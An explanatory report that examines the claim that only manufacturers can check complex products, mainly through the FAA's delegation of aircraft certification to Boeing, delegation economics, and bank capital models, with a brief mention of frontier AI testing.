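# The argument that only industry can oversee its own complex products: aircraft certification, bank risk models and frontier AI

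## What the expertise argument claims

Regulators of complicated products often let the manufacturer do part of the checking. In the United States, Boeing's own employees did much of the safety certification of the 737 MAX, an airliner model involved in two crashes that killed 346 people. Under the Basel rules, the international standards for bank safety, large banks may use their own statistical models to calculate how much capital they must hold against losses. The usual justification is that the firm's staff know the product best. The expertise argument is that a firm should check its own product because outsiders cannot understand it well enough. The same argument now appears in the debate over who should test frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models.

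Several other industries also do some of their own oversight. MPR News' *Not just airplanes* lists American railroads, which certify their own conductors and locomotive engineers, and the owners of offshore oil rigs, who do their own annual certifications. Drug companies test new drugs themselves, and scientists at the Food and Drug Administration then review the data. Brookings' *Boeing crisis illustrates risks of delegated regulatory authority* adds slaughterhouses, where a federal rule moved some hog inspection from government workers to plant employees.

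In this report, an overseer is the body, usually public, that is accountable for whether a product or firm is safe. Delegation means that the overseer assigns specified checks to the firm's employees but keeps legal responsibility. Critics use the term self-certification when the firm's own finding is final in practice, regardless of what the statute provides.

### The steps, and how much they claim

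The expertise argument claims that the people who understand a complex product work at the firm that builds it. An overseer cannot acquire their knowledge at a reasonable cost, or cannot do so fast enough for it to be useful, so the firm should check the product itself.

Bank regulators made the point about speed themselves, in statements from the 1990s onward that Weber (2010) collected in *New Governance, Financial Regulation, and Challenges to Legitimacy*. Laurence Meyer, a governor of the US Federal Reserve, told a conference in 2000 that snapshots of a large bank's balance sheet were not much help to supervisors: "Positions just change too rapidly." Weber reads the decision to bring banks' models into the rules as an attempt to fill an information gap that regulators could not fill alone.

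The expertise argument has stronger and weaker versions. People who make the strongest version claim that only industry can check its products. One competent outside check of the product is enough to refute that. The claim also implies that outsiders cannot supervise the firm's own checking, because an overseer who cannot understand the product cannot tell a good check from a bad one. Anyone who believes it should conclude that nobody outside the firm is overseeing the product at all.

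A more modest claim is that industry can check its own products more cheaply than a regulator can. According to MPR News, the acting head of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation regulator, told Congress that the agency would need nearly $2 billion and 10,000 new employees to stop relying on manufacturers' certification tests. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argues that hiring enough scientists and engineers to second-guess every design decision would be prohibitively expensive. It also argues that a public safety body faces scrutiny only after something goes wrong, and would therefore always demand more safety than the public would pay for. These are arguments about a budget, and a legislature can decide to spend the money. Money may not be quite enough, though, because the FAA struggled to attract and keep engineers whom companies like Boeing could pay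 more, according to Brookings.

The most moderate claim is that industry should do the checking under supervision, and it is also the easiest to defend. Congress authorised the FAA's delegation on condition that the agency monitored Boeing. Peter Van Doren, a senior fellow at Cato, told reporters that nobody second-guessed such arrangements "because it was working", with a few exceptions. A good record is some evidence that an arrangement works, but it is weak evidence about hazards that surface once in many years. An overseer also needs enough knowledge to choose what to re-examine and to recognise a poor answer, so even this claim depends on what outsiders can learn and what that would require.

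### The unstated premise

Even if every step of the argument is true, the conclusion follows only if those who know report what they know. Three ideas explain why they may not.

Information asymmetry means that one party to a decision knows more about it than the other. It does no harm by itself. Patients know less than their surgeons, but they usually do well because both want the operation to succeed.

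The problem starts with a conflict of interest, in which the firm gains from a decision but others bear some of the harm. How serious this conflict is in aviation is disputed. Some analysts argue that aircraft makers themselves suffer if they skimp on safety, because crashes tend to come soon and investigators can usually trace the blame. Brookings reports that argument and answers that the prospect did not stop Boeing from cutting corners when Wall Street expected a quick approval and Airbus, its chief rival, was ahead in the market. A company can have strong long-run reasons to be careful while its programme managers face a deadline this quarter.

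Regulatory capture occurs when an overseer comes to serve the interests of the industry it oversees, which can happen without bribery. Thomas McGarity, a law professor at the University of Texas, told MPR News that an official may expect to take a job with the regulated industry in a few years. Weber distinguishes "literal and softer forms" of capture and thinks the use of banks' models encourages both. Delegation makes the softer kind more likely because an official who relies on the firm for the facts will tend to adopt the firm's view of the product.

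The premise that the firm knows its product can also fail inside the firm, when an engineer or risk analyst has the knowledge and somebody else signs the form.

### When delegation pays

Economists have a standard model of this problem. An overseer must decide how lax the conditions on a product should be, on a scale from 0 (strictest) to 1 (laxest). The right answer depends on facts that only the firm knows, and to the overseer every point on the scale is equally likely to be right. The loss from a wrong decision is the square of the error. The firm prefers a decision that is laxer than the right answer by a fixed amount, b, which measures its conflict of interest.

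An overseer who decides alone does best by choosing the midpoint, 1/2. The average squared error is then 1/12, or about 0.083, the variance of a uniform distribution. A firm that decides alone always chooses the right answer plus b, so its squared error is b². Delegation therefore gives a smaller average error if b² is less than 1/12, which means b is below about 0.29. Even a firm whose preferred answer is off by a quarter of the scale does better than an overseer who knows nothing.

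If the overseer knows enough to narrow the possibilities to half the scale, the expected loss from deciding alone falls to 1/48, about 0.021, and the threshold falls to about 0.14. In general, the threshold is the width of the range the overseer cannot rule out, divided by the square root of 12. The case for delegation therefore strengthens in proportion to the overseer's ignorance, which is partly a matter of policy. An agency can reduce its ignorance by hiring experts. It can also delegate for so long that its staff forget how to check, which strengthens the case for delegating more.

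An overseer could ask the firm for information and keep the decision, but how much it learned would depend on how closely their interests aligned. In *Strategic Information Transmission*, Crawford and Sobel (1982) show that a better-informed party with different interests reports only which of several bands the truth lies in, and that these bands become more informative as the two sides' interests converge. In their uniform case, the truth is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1, and b measures how far apart the two sides' preferred decisions are. When b is 0.1, the firm can make just two believable reports, "below 0.3" and "above 0.3". The overseer would discount anything more precise because the firm has reason to shade it. Once b reaches 1/4, the firm's advice carries no information, as Krishna and Morgan (2004) point out in *Contracting for Information under Imperfect Commitment*.

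Dessein (2002), in *Authority and Communication in Organizations*, found that an overseer does better by delegating a decision to a better-informed party than by asking that party for information, as long as their conflict of interest is not too large relative to the overseer's uncertainty. He also found that keeping a veto typically leaves the overseer worse off unless the conflict is extreme. This is about the strongest theoretical support the expertise argument has. But "delegation" in these models means giving up the decision entirely, which is closer to self-certification than to the supervised arrangement most defenders have in mind.

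An overseer that can commit itself in advance does better by letting the firm choose up to a cap. *Benefiting from Bias* (Ball and Gao, 2023) sets out this classical result, in which the cap tightens as the firm's bias grows. In the uniform case the cap is 1 − b. The firm chooses the cap whenever the truth lies above 1 − 2b, and the average truth in that band is 1 − b, so the cap is the overseer's own best guess for those cases. The average loss drops to b² − 4b³/3, which stays below 1/12 until b reaches 1/2.

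| Firm's bias, b | Overseer decides alone | Overseer asks, then decides | Firm decides | Firm decides under the best cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.083 | 0.031 | 0.010 | 0.009 |
| 0.2 | 0.083 | 0.061 | 0.040 | 0.029 |
| 0.3 | 0.083 | 0.083 | 0.090 | 0.054 |
| 0.4 | 0.083 | 0.083 | 0.160 | 0.075 |

The cap hardly matters when the bias is small, but at a bias of 0.3 it determines whether delegation is worthwhile. Krishna and Morgan, who also allow the overseer to pay the firm for candour, similarly conclude that an overseer that can bind itself should never simply hand authority to whoever has the information.

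All this assumes that the overseer knows b, the gap between what the firm wants and what the public wants, but it may have only a rough idea. Tanner (2018), in *Optimal Delegation under Unknown Bias*, shows that one cap for every firm is still the best rule if the overseer is sufficiently averse to large errors. The overseer also doesn't need to know how likely each state of the world is, which is a natural worry with a new technology. He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Delegation without Priors*, judge each rule by its worst case. A fixed choice at the midpoint can miss by 1/2, so its worst loss is 1/4, and among simple rules full delegation is best up to b = 1/2, so the overseer's ignorance again favours the firm. But the best rule they find is more guarded. It keeps a strict default always available, forbids the options just above it, and allows a higher range whose limits the overseer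 sets partly at random. A firm then leaves the default only when its case is strong enough to justify a large jump. At b = 1/2 this cuts the worst-case loss from 0.25 to about 0.17. Few regulators could defend setting a firm's permissions at random, but a default with a hurdle above it is an ordinary device.

### What the model leaves out

In the basic model, the firm is never wrong. If its estimate of the right answer instead has a random error with variance s², the expected loss from delegation is b² + s². Even a perfectly honest firm can then do worse than an ignorant overseer if s² is large enough, because the firm sincerely reports a mistaken estimate.

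The firm is also assumed to know the answer without having to investigate. Ball and Gao drop that assumption and make investigation costly. The overseer may then do well to forbid the decision that the firm would take if it had learned nothing, so that the firm does worse by not investigating. Deimen and Szalay (2018), in *Delegated Expertise, Authority, and Communication*, make a related argument against Dessein's conclusion. An expert who controls the decision investigates what matters to the expert. An expert who must persuade somebody else may investigate what matters to that person, since advice based on the expert's own concerns would carry little weight. Under those conditions, the overseer does better by asking for advice than by delegating the decision. This advantage disappears if the overseer can't see which questions the expert investigated, though the overseer doesn't need to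 see what the expert found.

Sobel and Crawford's model also leaves out audits, so the firm can say anything because nobody can test its report. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* contrasts their approach with models of "verifiable disclosure", in which the informed party can withhold information but cannot lie. Real oversight falls between the two, because an inspector can demand test records, but only if the inspector knows that the tests took place. The model omits penalties as well. A firm that expects a large penalty for a bad outcome wants something closer to what the public wants, so its b shrinks. A penalty only works this way if someone can establish afterwards what the firm knew. The overseer in the model also always minimises the public's loss, so capture cannot arise.

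### What to ask of each case

These gaps suggest four questions for anyone who cites the 737 MAX, bank models or any other episode for or against the expertise argument.

Three questions help test the argument in a particular case. The first is whether the firm's experts saw the hazard, since a firm can know far more than its overseer and still know too little. If nobody inside saw it, a conflict of interest cannot fully explain the failure, and an outside check that used the same methods might also have missed it. The second is whether the experts' knowledge reached the decision. If an engineer or analyst saw the danger but the finding never reached the people deciding, the fault lies in the argument's unstated premise, and more expertise inside the firm would not have helped. The third is whether the overseer could have checked. If outsiders of ordinary competence could have found the problem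 once they had the documents, the claim that only industry can check is false for that product, and the remaining dispute is about staff, money and access.

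## How the FAA came to rely on manufacturers' employees

A new airliner needs several approvals from the FAA, and two of them matter most for the history of delegation. A type certificate approves the design. Each aircraft also needs its own airworthiness certificate, which confirms that it was built to that design and is safe to fly.

The *Official Report of the Special Committee* (2020), by the Special Committee to Review the FAA's Aircraft Certification Process, describes how a design earns a type certificate. The FAA and the manufacturer first settle which regulations apply. The manufacturer then plans the necessary tests, inspections and analyses and carries them out. The FAA makes its own test flights before it decides whether to issue the certificate. The process usually takes five to eight years.

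The manufacturer has to show that its design complies with the regulations, and the FAA has to find that it does. The FAA can delegate this finding to an authorized representative, a company employee who decides on the agency's behalf whether other employees have shown compliance. The FAA still issues the type certificate and remains responsible for it.

### From individual designees to company units

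Private individuals, known as designees, did some of this work for the government before the FAA existed. The Commerce Department appointed the first in 1927 to give pilots medical examinations. A 1938 law added engineers, factory inspectors and pilot examiners. Boeing employees served as designees on the 707 in the 1950s, and in 1956 the government began to delegate to whole manufacturers as well as to individuals. The Federal Aviation Act of 1958 let the new FAA continue the practice.

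Congress had doubts about delegation in 1973, but the system stayed as it was. Representative Jack Brooks said that "it appears the regulated are regulating themselves", which he thought called for exceptionally critical oversight. The head of the FAA answered that using the private sector's technical skills was a practical necessity. The chairman of the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents, said the problems he had seen came mostly from how the FAA carried out delegation, not from the idea itself.

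In 2005, at the direction of Congress, the FAA issued a rule that replaced its several schemes for delegating to companies with the Organization Designation Authorization (ODA), under which a company runs a unit that acts for the FAA. The ODA widened the range of tasks a company could take on and let more companies apply, according to *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), an investigation by the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure. Boeing moved to the ODA in 2009 and used it for the 787, the 737 MAX and the 777X.

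Congress told the FAA to delegate more in Acts passed in 2012 and 2018. The 2012 Act also required the agency to work with industry on problems in its certification process. The FAA set up a committee to do this, co-chaired by an FAA manager and a Boeing employee who worked on the company's ODA. The FAA began expanding the programme on the committee's recommendations. The 2018 Act required progress towards "full utilization" of delegation and ordered the FAA to create an office to oversee ODA. The agency created the office in March 2019, the month of the second 737 MAX crash.

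### Who chooses and pays the representatives

The manufacturer pays its authorized representatives' salaries and benefits, and its managers supervise them. The FAA relies on rules to keep them independent. Engineers need eight years of experience to qualify. The head of their unit needs at least five years of working with the FAA on similar projects, but must also be a full-time employee of the company. The company must protect the unit from pressure over schedules and budgets, and must not give representatives other duties that conflict with their work for the FAA.

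Before ODA, the FAA approved each appointment. It now approves the company's selection process, and after an initial period of up to two years the company appoints representatives without the FAA's approval. *FAA Needs To Strengthen Its Risk Assessment and Oversight Approach* (2011), an audit by the Transportation Department's Office of Inspector General, describes a case at one manufacturer that already chose its own representatives. FAA engineers wanted to remove a representative who had found that an aircraft's fuel system complied with the rules. They believed that it clearly did not and that he was taking the company's side. The manufacturer disagreed and took nearly a year to suspend him, during which he continued to approve data for the FAA. The FAA removed him permanently only after the auditors' visit.

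The same manufacturer promoted a former designee to a management post in its ODA unit, although the FAA had written in its records that he consistently lacked integrity and should never represent the agency. In both cases the FAA's engineers had seen the problem and knew enough to judge the representative's work, but they no longer controlled who did it.

Under the old system, an engineering designee had a contact at the FAA who oversaw the work. At Boeing, ODA placed company managers and advisers between the representatives and the FAA's specialists, partly to reduce the number of inquiries reaching the agency. The House Committee quotes a former Boeing engineer who had worked under both systems and told *The Seattle Times* that, under the old one, "we knew we'd lose our livelihood" for failing to decide as the FAA would. He said that check no longer existed under ODA.

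In a November 2016 Boeing survey of its own representatives, 39% of respondents perceived potential "undue pressure" and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. Two former heads of the 737 MAX programme told the committee that they knew of the survey but did not consider undue pressure a significant problem. The results suggest that the rules on independence were not working as written for a sizeable minority, although a survey of perceptions cannot establish that anyone made a wrong finding.

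### How an item passes from the FAA to the company

The FAA never lets representatives grant exemptions, depart from its policy or approve unproven technology. It also reserves the writing of "special conditions", which are rules for a single design with an unusual feature that existing regulations do not cover. Whether it delegates anything else depends on how risky the item is and how much it trusts the company. An FAA order states that the value of the agency's involvement falls "when appropriate trust and designee capability exists", so items tend to move to the company as a project goes on.

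The Special Committee counted 93 certification plans for the 737 MAX, of which the FAA at first kept 58 and delegated 35. The FAA also kept 67 of 129 flight-test plans. The House Committee uses figures from the Transportation Department's Inspector General, who found that Boeing had 28 of 87 certification plans in 2013. On either count, the FAA began with most of the plans. By November 2016, four months before the FAA issued the certificate, the Inspector General's figures put Boeing's share at 79 of 91, which left the FAA with about one in eight.

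A regulator that has studied a design for several years may reasonably delegate work that now looks routine. But the FAA's view of the risk depends heavily on what the manufacturer tells it early in the project. If the manufacturer later changes a feature, or initially described it as minor, the FAA may already have delegated the item to the company. Safety documents for MCAS, the flight-control software that pushed the aircraft's nose down in both crashes, were among the items that the FAA first kept and then delegated.

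### The case for delegation, and the numbers behind it

Defenders of delegation argue that the FAA alone would lack both the up-to-date knowledge and the staff to certify aircraft. The Special Committee reported that certification experts at the FAA and in industry believed a system staffed entirely by the FAA would fall behind. FAA employees often come from industry, but they can lose touch with new technology after some years in government. The committee also argued that without delegation or many more engineers, the FAA would "suppress industry under a regulatory backlog". It rejected the term self-certification because representatives work under FAA supervision and to FAA standards, and it pointed out that Canada and Europe delegate too.

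The Secretary of Transportation had asked this committee to suggest improvements, not to find fault, and its account of the system relies heavily on how it should work under the rules. FAA staff were less confident. In a survey the agency commissioned in 2019–20, 54% of respondents in its certification service thought it did not delegate appropriately. Only a quarter of the staff surveyed across the FAA's safety organisation replied, so those with complaints may be over-represented.

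The FAA's certification service had about 1,340 staff in 2020, compared with roughly 7,500 private designees. Boeing alone had 1,399 authorized representatives, 1,004 of them in engineering. In 2015 the FAA had about 700 certification engineers nationwide.

The FAA's Seattle-area office that oversees Boeing was far smaller than Boeing's unit. An international panel that reviewed the 737 MAX for the FAA in 2019 counted 45 employees in the office, including 24 engineers, only six of them senior. The Inspector General later counted 42 employees, which meant Boeing had more than 30 representatives for each one. The panel found that the office had two technical staff for each Boeing aircraft programme, some of them new engineers with little certification experience.

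In 2019 the FAA estimated that it would need 10,000 more employees to do without the manufacturers' staff, which would make its certification service more than eight times as large. That is a good argument against abolishing delegation, but a much weaker one against supervising it better. At the estimate's rate of roughly $200,000 per employee, doubling the staff of the FAA's Boeing office would cost about $9 million.

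Defenders also argue that an arrangement that regularly let dangerous designs through could hardly have produced the US safety record. The Special Committee reports that the US airline fatality rate fell from 80.9 per 100 million passengers in 1996 to 0.6 in 2019. According to a hearing memo from the U.S. House of Representatives (2019), US airlines had one passenger death in more than 90 million flights over a decade.

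They are still an imprecise measure of how well certification works. Both 737 MAX crashes happened in the 2019 fiscal year, but foreign airlines were flying the planes, so the American rate does not include the 346 deaths. Fatalities also depend on pilots, maintenance and air traffic control. Investigators identified a cause for 122 of the jets lost worldwide between 1983 and 1992. They attributed 84 of those losses to crew error and 16 to a failure of the aircraft's design, systems or structure. Airlines can therefore become much safer even if the checking of designs stays the same or gets worse.

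### Warnings before the 737 MAX

After a 1979 crash killed 273 people, a National Academy of Sciences committee examined the FAA's certification programme. It reported in 1980 that delegation was sound, but that FAA staff were falling so far behind the manufacturers' designees that oversight was becoming superficial.

Thirteen years later, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that the FAA had not fixed this. Mead (1993), GAO's director of transportation issues, told a House subcommittee in *Aircraft Certification* that the number of designees working on new large aircraft had risen from 299 in 1980 to 1,287 in 1992, while the number of FAA engineers and test pilots for the same work had risen from 89 to 117. GAO's *Aircraft Certification* (1993), the report behind his testimony, found that FAA staff no longer approved test plans or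 analyses of hypothetical system failures.

The Boeing 747-400, certified in 1989, was the clearest example. FAA engineers did not understand its flight management system, which runs the navigation and monitors other systems, so they let Boeing's designees approve all of it. For ten more systems, including the brakes, they delegated key analyses that the agency had kept for itself on earlier aircraft. The FAA's current policy, by contrast, reserves new technology for the agency's own staff.

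Mead traced the lack of knowledge to ordinary management failures. Of the 12 engineers who approved aircraft software, only one had attended a software course in three years. Turnover was high because engineers who wanted promotion had to leave the certification unit. In the Seattle branch for electrical, mechanical and software systems, the share with at least six years' certification experience fell from 58% in 1987 to about 17% in 1993. The FAA had identified a need for 23 in-house experts to help such staff but employed eight. It had authorised only 11 posts and said it could not attract enough qualified people to fill them.

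One of those experts learned by chance, from somebody in industry, that Boeing's proposed design for the 777 left out "crack stoppers", devices on the fuselage skin that keep cracks from growing to an unsafe size. The FAA engineer on the project had not consulted him because she believed there was no problem. He intervened, and by his account Boeing began to review its testing. Once he knew of the omission, a competent outsider could evidently check this part of a very advanced aircraft.

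GAO found that certification generally produced safe designs, largely because of the manufacturers' expertise and commitment, and that it was unclear how much the FAA added. That supports the expertise argument in normal times, but it also means that when a manufacturer did make a mistake, there was little else to catch it. In 1991 a Boeing 767 crashed in Thailand, killing 223 people, after a thrust reverser, which slows the aircraft on landing, deployed in flight. Investigators found that neither flight nor wind-tunnel tests had verified how the design would cope with this at high speed. The NTSB's representative told GAO that the FAA had added little value in that case.

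The audits of ODA described similar gaps. The Office of Inspector General's 2011 audit found 45 instances in FAA reviews between 2005 and 2008 that indicated the agency had not read a manufacturer's certification plan carefully in advance. In one, the manufacturer had no evidence that critical tests on a new engine component had taken place. Fortune (2019) reports that a separate 2012 investigation by the department's auditors confirmed employees' complaints that the FAA had not done enough to "hold Boeing accountable". Many of those employees said they had faced retaliation for speaking up.

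In January 2013, the Boeing 787's new lithium batteries caught fire twice, once on a Japan Airlines aircraft at Boston after it had landed. Regulators grounded the 787 worldwide for three and a half months, until Boeing enclosed the battery in a titanium box that could contain a fire. The NTSB concluded that Boeing's safety assessment had failed to consider the most severe effects of a short circuit inside a battery cell, and that the FAA had missed the omission in its review. According to AVweb's *FAA Doesnt Do Most Aircraft Certification Work*, a trade-press article, the NTSB also criticised the FAA's guidance and oversight, which had allowed a critical safety test to go undone.

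The NTSB's finding, as the House Committee quotes it, describes an incomplete analysis, not a suppressed warning. The firm's superior knowledge of its product did not extend to this hazard. The FAA reviewed the assessment and had a chance to catch the omission, but access to the document was not enough. Somebody at the agency also had to know what a complete battery assessment would contain. Investigators did find the gap, but only after a fire, when they knew where to look.

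Another audit by the DOT Office of Inspector General, *FAA Lacks an Effective Staffing Model and Risk-Based Oversight Process* (October 2015), found that the FAA's model for predicting how many staff it needed left out the office that oversaw Boeing. That office had about 40 people at the time, so the agency did not know whether that was enough. On the six oversight teams the auditors examined, 70 of 159 inspectors and engineers had not completed the minimum number of inspections in the previous fiscal year. One inspector was responsible for nearly 400 representatives in manufacturing and had reviewed the work of nine, while the auditors' statistician thought a proper sample would be almost 60.

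The inspections that did take place often focused on minor problems. In audits of five companies, roughly half of the 123 findings concerned matters such as paperwork errors. One finding was that a company had used its marketing name instead of its official name on a technical document. This doesn't prove that any particular aircraft was unsafe, but an overseer who spends scarce time on names and forms is unlikely to find a flaw in a safety analysis.

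By that year the FAA was also pursuing 13 enforcement cases against Boeing. Most concerned known problems that the company had not fixed, had not kept from recurring or had been slow to report. They involved fuel-tank flammability, millions of wrongly shaped fasteners, tools left inside aircraft and subcontractors who falsified certification records. Boeing settled all 13 in December 2015. It paid $12 million and promised to improve its procedures, and it faced paying up to $24 million more if it broke the terms over the next five years.

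One term of the settlement required that the two most senior people in Boeing's ODA unit "will not advocate" for the company. The FAA therefore knew, more than a year before it certified the 737 MAX, that people who were supposed to represent it had been arguing Boeing's case. In 2019 *The Washington Post* reported that Boeing had not met some of its obligations and that the FAA had not imposed the further penalties. Even the full $36 million would have been small for Boeing, whose gross profit in 2018 was nearly $20 billion.

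### How much of its own work did Boeing certify?

Critics of delegation often say that Boeing certified 96% of its own work, though it is hard to find a published calculation behind that number. The nearest official figure is about 94%, but it covers four American manufacturers in 2018 and does not give Boeing's share. The Inspector General took it from FAA data, and the House Committee repeats it in a footnote. Other official figures are also high, but they count different things.

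| Share done by the manufacturer | What it counts | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| 70–75% | Certification activities in the early 1980s, as FAA staff estimated them | Mead |
| 95% | Certification activities for the Boeing 747-400, certified in 1989 | Mead |
| About 90% | Findings of compliance for one new design at an unnamed manufacturer | Office of Inspector General, 2011 |
| About 90% | Design decisions for all of one unnamed manufacturer's aircraft | Office of Inspector General, 2015 |
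| 87% | Items on the 737 MAX by November 2016 (79 of 91) | House Committee |
| About 94% | Certification activities at four manufacturers in 2018 | House Committee |

A simple count of activities gives a routine check the same weight as the analysis of a flight-control failure, so a manufacturer that approved 60% of the items could have decided more of the dangerous ones than a manufacturer that approved 94%. Heavy delegation also began before ODA, since the share on the 747-400 had reached 95% sixteen years before the ODA rule. ODA's larger effect was on who chose the people making the findings and how easily those people could talk to the FAA.

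## What changed in aircraft certification after the crashes

In December 2020, 21 months after the second 737 MAX crash, Congress changed the rules on delegation. The *Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act* (2020) kept Organization Designation Authorization (ODA), but it restored the FAA's say over who the authorized representatives are and required manufacturers to disclose more about their designs.

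### What the 2020 Act altered

Since January 2022, a company that designs aircraft or engines has needed the FAA's approval for each new representative. The company still picks the candidate, and the FAA has 30 days to accept or reject them. The FAA can also withdraw its approval at any time and for any reason, and no court can review the withdrawal. The agency would no longer have to wait for the company to act, as it did for nearly a year in the fuel-system case from the 2011 audit. With the FAA's permission, a candidate can start work while the application is pending, but if the FAA then rejects the candidate, it must review every decision the person made in the meantime.

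The Act also restored direct contact between representatives and the FAA's specialists, which under Boeing's ODA had gone through company managers. Neither the company nor the FAA may now stop a representative from talking to agency staff. For makers of large airliners and their engines, the FAA must assign its own specialists as advisers, who stay in regular contact with the representatives and monitor their work. The FAA's *Certification Reform Efforts* reports that in October 2021 the agency gave its teams for Boeing, Pratt & Whitney and General Electric 60 days to appoint these advisers.

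A supervisor at an airliner manufacturer who interferes with a representative's work for the FAA now faces a civil penalty. Interference includes "blatant or egregious" conduct, such as threats and harassment, and assigning duties that conflict with that work. It doesn't obviously include a small pay rise or a dull assignment. Representatives report interference to an office inside the company, which investigates the company's own managers and sends the results to the FAA.

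The disclosure rules cover software like MCAS, which could push the 737 MAX's nose down by itself. A manufacturer must give the FAA the design details and failure modes of any system that changes an airliner's flight path without a command from the crew. It must also report any handling problem that would violate the regulations if software did not correct it, and any later change that would materially alter its earlier disclosures. Flight manuals must describe such automatic systems. A company that wants to amend an existing type certificate, as Boeing did for the MAX, must list all the new and changed systems it knows of in a single document at the start.

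A company that knowingly breaks the main disclosure rules faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, a small sum for a firm of Boeing's size. The penalty for individuals may be a stronger deterrent. A pilot with an airline licence who knowingly makes a false statement about these systems on a manufacturer's behalf loses that licence.

The Act still lets the FAA delegate findings and safety assessments for design features whose failure could be hazardous or catastrophic. But the FAA must first review and validate the underlying assumptions about human behaviour, such as how quickly pilots will respond to a fault, unless it decides that the matter is a "routine task".

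Congress also drew on expertise outside the manufacturer. When a company applies for a new airliner's type certificate, the FAA must convene a team from across the agency, which can include specialists from NASA or the Air Force. The team recommends which findings the FAA should keep, and the FAA must answer each recommendation in writing. The agency also uses technical advisory boards, whose members are independent of the project they review. It formed one for the 737 MAX's recertification and another for the 777X. The use of these boards suggests that people outside the manufacturer can understand a modern airliner well enough to help review it.

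The Act authorised $27 million a year for three years to recruit and retain technical staff. The FAA's 2019 estimate implied a cost of roughly $200,000 per employee, so the funding would pay for about 135 people, or a tenth of the certification service's staff in 2020.

### What it left in place

Boeing still employs, pays and nominates the people who make findings for the FAA, and the agency can still delegate most of those findings. The FAA must inspect the delegated work regularly, but the Act requires a formal audit of each ODA unit only once every seven years. Later amendments have adjusted this arrangement without replacing it. Under *49 U.S.C. § 44736*, which covers ODA, the FAA must now ensure that representatives receive recurrent training on their obligations and on how to report safety concerns. PolicyRisk's *Title 49, §44741* shows that Congress has extended the $3 million in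 annual funding for approving representatives to 2028.

The FAA was slow to carry out parts of the Act. Congress wanted manufacturers to have a safety management system by December 2024. Such a system is a company-wide process for finding hazards and checking that the remedies work. The FAA did not publish the final rule until April 2024, and Boeing has until 2027 to comply. The Act also required the agency to convene a panel of experts within 30 days to review Boeing's safety culture and its ODA. The FAA appointed the panel in January 2023, two years late.

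### The expert panel of February 2024

The panel had 24 members from NASA, the FAA, unions, airlines and other manufacturers, along with independent experts. Its February 2024 report, the FAA's *Section 103 Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA) for Transport Airplanes Expert Panel Review*, contained 27 findings and 53 recommendations. Members had read more than 4,000 pages of Boeing documents and interviewed more than 250 people at Boeing and the FAA. Each recommendation needed the support of at least 18 members, so neither a few dissenters nor the manufacturers' representatives alone could block one.

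In 2021, Boeing separated the management of its ODA unit from its design engineers and business units. The panel thought this reduced the opportunities for interference and retaliation but did not remove them, especially in decisions about pay and whom to furlough first. Some representatives said that after they raised concerns, their managers treated them differently or changed their assignments. Some engineers had little or no contact with their new supervisors and in practice still reported to the old ones. Company supervisors with power over a representative's pay and career also took part in the annual audit of that person's work for the FAA. The panel asked Boeing for data on whether its protective measures were working, but Boeing supplied none.

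Most of these pressures are subtle ones that the Act's definition of interference does not seem to cover. The panel relied on interviews and surveys, so it established that the problem persisted after the reorganisation, but not how often it changed a finding.

The panel found a disconnect between senior management and other employees on safety culture. Employees were unsure which reporting system to use and doubted that the main one was anonymous, so they usually took safety concerns to their managers. The panel could not verify that anyone systematically recorded and resolved those concerns. It also calculated that product safety accounted for about 4% of executives' annual incentive award in 2022.

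Some findings weaken the expertise argument's first premise, that the firm's staff know the product best. Boeing's experienced representatives were retiring or leaving, many during the pandemic, and those who stayed had less time to train their successors. Its specialists in human factors, the study of how people use machines, had set the industry's standard when Boeing developed the 757 and 767. Reorganisations and downsizing then eroded the group, which Boeing told the panel it was rebuilding. A manufacturer's advantage in knowledge depends on whom it currently employs, and it can lose that expertise much as a regulator can.

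The FAA was also losing experienced people from the team that oversaw Boeing's ODA. FAA staff described cases in which agency managers had reached agreements with Boeing that overruled both the FAA's oversight team and Boeing's own representatives, without consulting either. Hiring more engineers would not stop managers from overruling technical staff in this way. In its September 2024 response, *Review Panel's Final Report on Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA)*, the FAA agreed with all 53 of the panel's recommendations, 44 for Boeing, seven for the FAA and two for both.

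### Who signs for each aircraft

In the best-known change after the crashes, the FAA stopped Boeing from issuing airworthiness certificates, the approvals of individual aircraft. It did so for the 737 MAX in 2019 and for the 787 in 2022, after problems with production quality.

| Period | Who issued 737 MAX certificates | Who issued 787 certificates |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 to 2022 | FAA | Boeing |
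| 2022 to 28 September 2025 | FAA | FAA |
| 29 September 2025 to 19 July 2026 | Boeing and the FAA in alternate weeks, for some aircraft | Boeing and the FAA in alternate weeks, for some aircraft |
| From 20 July 2026 | Boeing | Boeing |

Checking each MAX against its approved design was an odd response to the original failure, because the flaw in MCAS was in the design itself. Even a perfect check would not have removed it. Boeing's representatives, meanwhile, kept their delegated authority to make findings about designs.

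A production failure tested the change more directly. On 5 January 2024, a door plug (a panel that fills an unused exit opening) blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737-9 MAX at about 14,800 feet. Seven passengers and a flight attendant had minor injuries. The two seats closest to the hole were empty.

Four bolts that should have held the door plug in place had been missing since before delivery, according to the NTSB's *In-Flight Separation of Left Mid Exit Door Plug, Alaska Airlines Flight 1282* (2025). Boeing's workers had opened the plug in September 2023 so that a contractor could repair nearby rivets. Company rules required them to create a removal record, which would have triggered an inspection once the plug was closed. Nobody created the record or inspected the closed plug. The only member of the door team with experience of the job was on leave.

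The FAA must have issued this aircraft's airworthiness certificate itself, while the bolts were missing. The aircraft was still in the factory in September 2023, and the FAA did not let Boeing issue certificates for any MAX between 2019 and September 2025.

An airworthiness certificate is issued at the last stage of production. By then, an inspector depends heavily on the manufacturer's records to know which parts workers have disturbed, and there was no record of the work on the door plug. The NTSB found that even the plug's gradual upward movement on earlier flights would not have been visible in a routine preflight inspection. Having the government sign the certificate instead of Boeing removed a conflict of interest at the final stage, but it did not add an inspector to check the plug when workers closed it.

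People other than Boeing's engineers could have understood this hazard. Boeing's instruction for removing parts was more than 50 pages long and had had compliance problems for at least ten years. Employees filed 35 internal reports about it between January 2019 and April 2024. Boeing opened a risk assessment of the removal process in June 2023 and had not finished it by the time of the accident. The company knew that the procedure was failing, though it didn't know about this particular aircraft.

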